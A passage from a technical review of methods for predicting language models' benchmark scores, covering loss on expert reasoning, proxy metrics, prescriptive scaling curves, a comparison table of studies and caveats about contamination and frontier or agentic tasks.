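The choice of text matters far more than the weights. Replacing the benchmark's answers with expert reasoning cut the average error from 5.2 points to 1.5, and adding the weights lowered it only slightly further, to 1.4. Koh and colleagues suggest that a small model's loss is more informative on text that resembles its training data, and continuous reasoning resembles web documents more than a bare answer or a heavily formatted solution does.

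However, these errors come from predicting the scores of a large model that had already been trained. The team compared both models at 15 points in training, fitted a curve to four fifths of the points and tested it on the rest. A developer would need the large model's scores to do the same. The number of training tokens might also predict the held-out scores well, but the comparison doesn't include that simple baseline.

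A more demanding test used curves fitted to models trained on one corpus to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The predictions were within 1.5 points on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the method predicted 54.3% and the model scored 44.6%. The method still picked the better corpus on all five benchmarks. When rBridge used models of under 100 million parameters to rank the 25 *DataDecide* corpora, its decision accuracy averaged 80.8% across ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

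*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extends the idea beyond loss. The researchers run the model once over an expert solution and compute ten statistics for each token, including how uncertain the model is and whether the expert's token is among its top five choices. They then average each statistic in eight ways, such as giving more weight to rare tokens, to produce 80 measurements.

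A learned combination of 80 measurements ranked 18 reasoning models on six benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for web-text loss. On the same test, rBridge reached 0.33. The best single measurement, chosen using other benchmarks, reached 0.54, and a combination of three measurements reached 0.78.

This is a hard test for web-text loss. The models have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and come from families that differ in training data and tokenizer, so equal losses don't imply equal abilities. They have also had different post-training, which can greatly improve their reasoning even if they get no better, or get worse, at predicting web pages. A low correlation here is therefore weak evidence about how well loss works for comparing base models that differ only in size.

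The test also favors the combined methods, which learned from the scores of 60% of the models on four of the six benchmarks before being tested on the other two. Loss was not fitted to any scores. The gap between 0.81 and 0.36 therefore reflects the value of past scores as well as that of expert solutions. A developer with a completely new kind of task, or without benchmark results for similar models, should expect a smaller gap.

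The same study also ranked the 25 *DataDecide* corpora. One measurement reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. This was the best of the study's 80 measurements, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

A third experiment used early checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to forecast its scores after about 18 times as many training steps. The expert-solution method missed by 2.4 points on average over ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for compute alone. It had the lowest error on five tasks, web-text loss on three, and compute on two. One of the three was ARC-Easy, where web-text loss missed by 0.1 points.

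### Predicting what post-training can achieve

Most of these forecasts describe base models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how well a model with a given pretraining budget could perform after good post-training, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for thousands of publicly released models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

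The team tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking what share of the next period's models fell below them. The share differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that did not depend on compute. The curves were stable on four of six benchmarks, but later models did better than predicted on mathematics because improved methods produced higher scores from the same amount of compute.

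A developer can use such a curve to set a realistic target, but not to choose between two base models trained with the same compute. The curve shows the best results that other developers have achieved, and a particular model may fall well short of them.

### Comparing the methods

The errors in the next table come from different tasks and different kinds of prediction, so they aren't a ranking of the methods.

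| Study | What a developer needs | What it predicts | Reported error or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 small models with the target's data mix | Scores on single multiple-choice tasks | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Many runs above chance, with a fixed data mix | Scores with up to 6.7 times more compute | 2.0 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Small models and worked solutions, ideally several seeds | Scores on tasks where small models are near zero | 4.3 points (median) |
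| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Past runs and the first 20% of the new one | Scores later in the run | 2.0 points |
| Koh and colleagues | Expert reasoning with token probabilities, and some scores from the large model | Scores of the large model at other points in training | 1.4 points |
| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Expert solutions and scores on other tasks | Ranking of different models | Rank correlation of 0.81 |
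| Zhang and colleagues | Scores of many post-trained models | Near-best score for a given amount of compute | 2.2 points (coverage) |

The direct law and the ladder are the most practical methods when the planned model has the same data mix and architecture as the small ones. The direct law is simpler if the small models score well above chance and the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, while the ladder can handle varying ratios. When the small models score near zero, hints are more promising than either method, provided good solutions exist. Expert solutions are most useful when the candidates differ in training data or post-training, where average loss is the least reliable predictor.

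Contamination can make all of these methods misleading. If benchmark questions and answers have leaked into the training data, memorising them lowers the model's task loss and raises its score. The forecast may then be accurate even though the model is less skilled than its loss and score suggest. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination in frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME problems, but this result covers only one benchmark.

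Expert text creates a similar problem, because a model trained on another model's outputs may predict that model's style of reasoning well even if it is no better at solving problems. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reduces the dependence on one style by averaging over solutions from three expert models, though all three are language models. The paper does not measure how much worse the method works when the expert is weak. rBridge also requires token probabilities from the expert, which rules out human experts and models whose developers don't release those probabilities.

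Apart from Meta's forecast for ARC-Challenge, these tests involve models well below the frontier. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, using the average logarithm of the pass rate. Both forecasts concern short problems with clear answers. The methods in the table have no comparable test on long agentic tasks. In those tasks, a model takes many steps and can recover from a mistake, so a single expert solution may poorly predict its chance of success.
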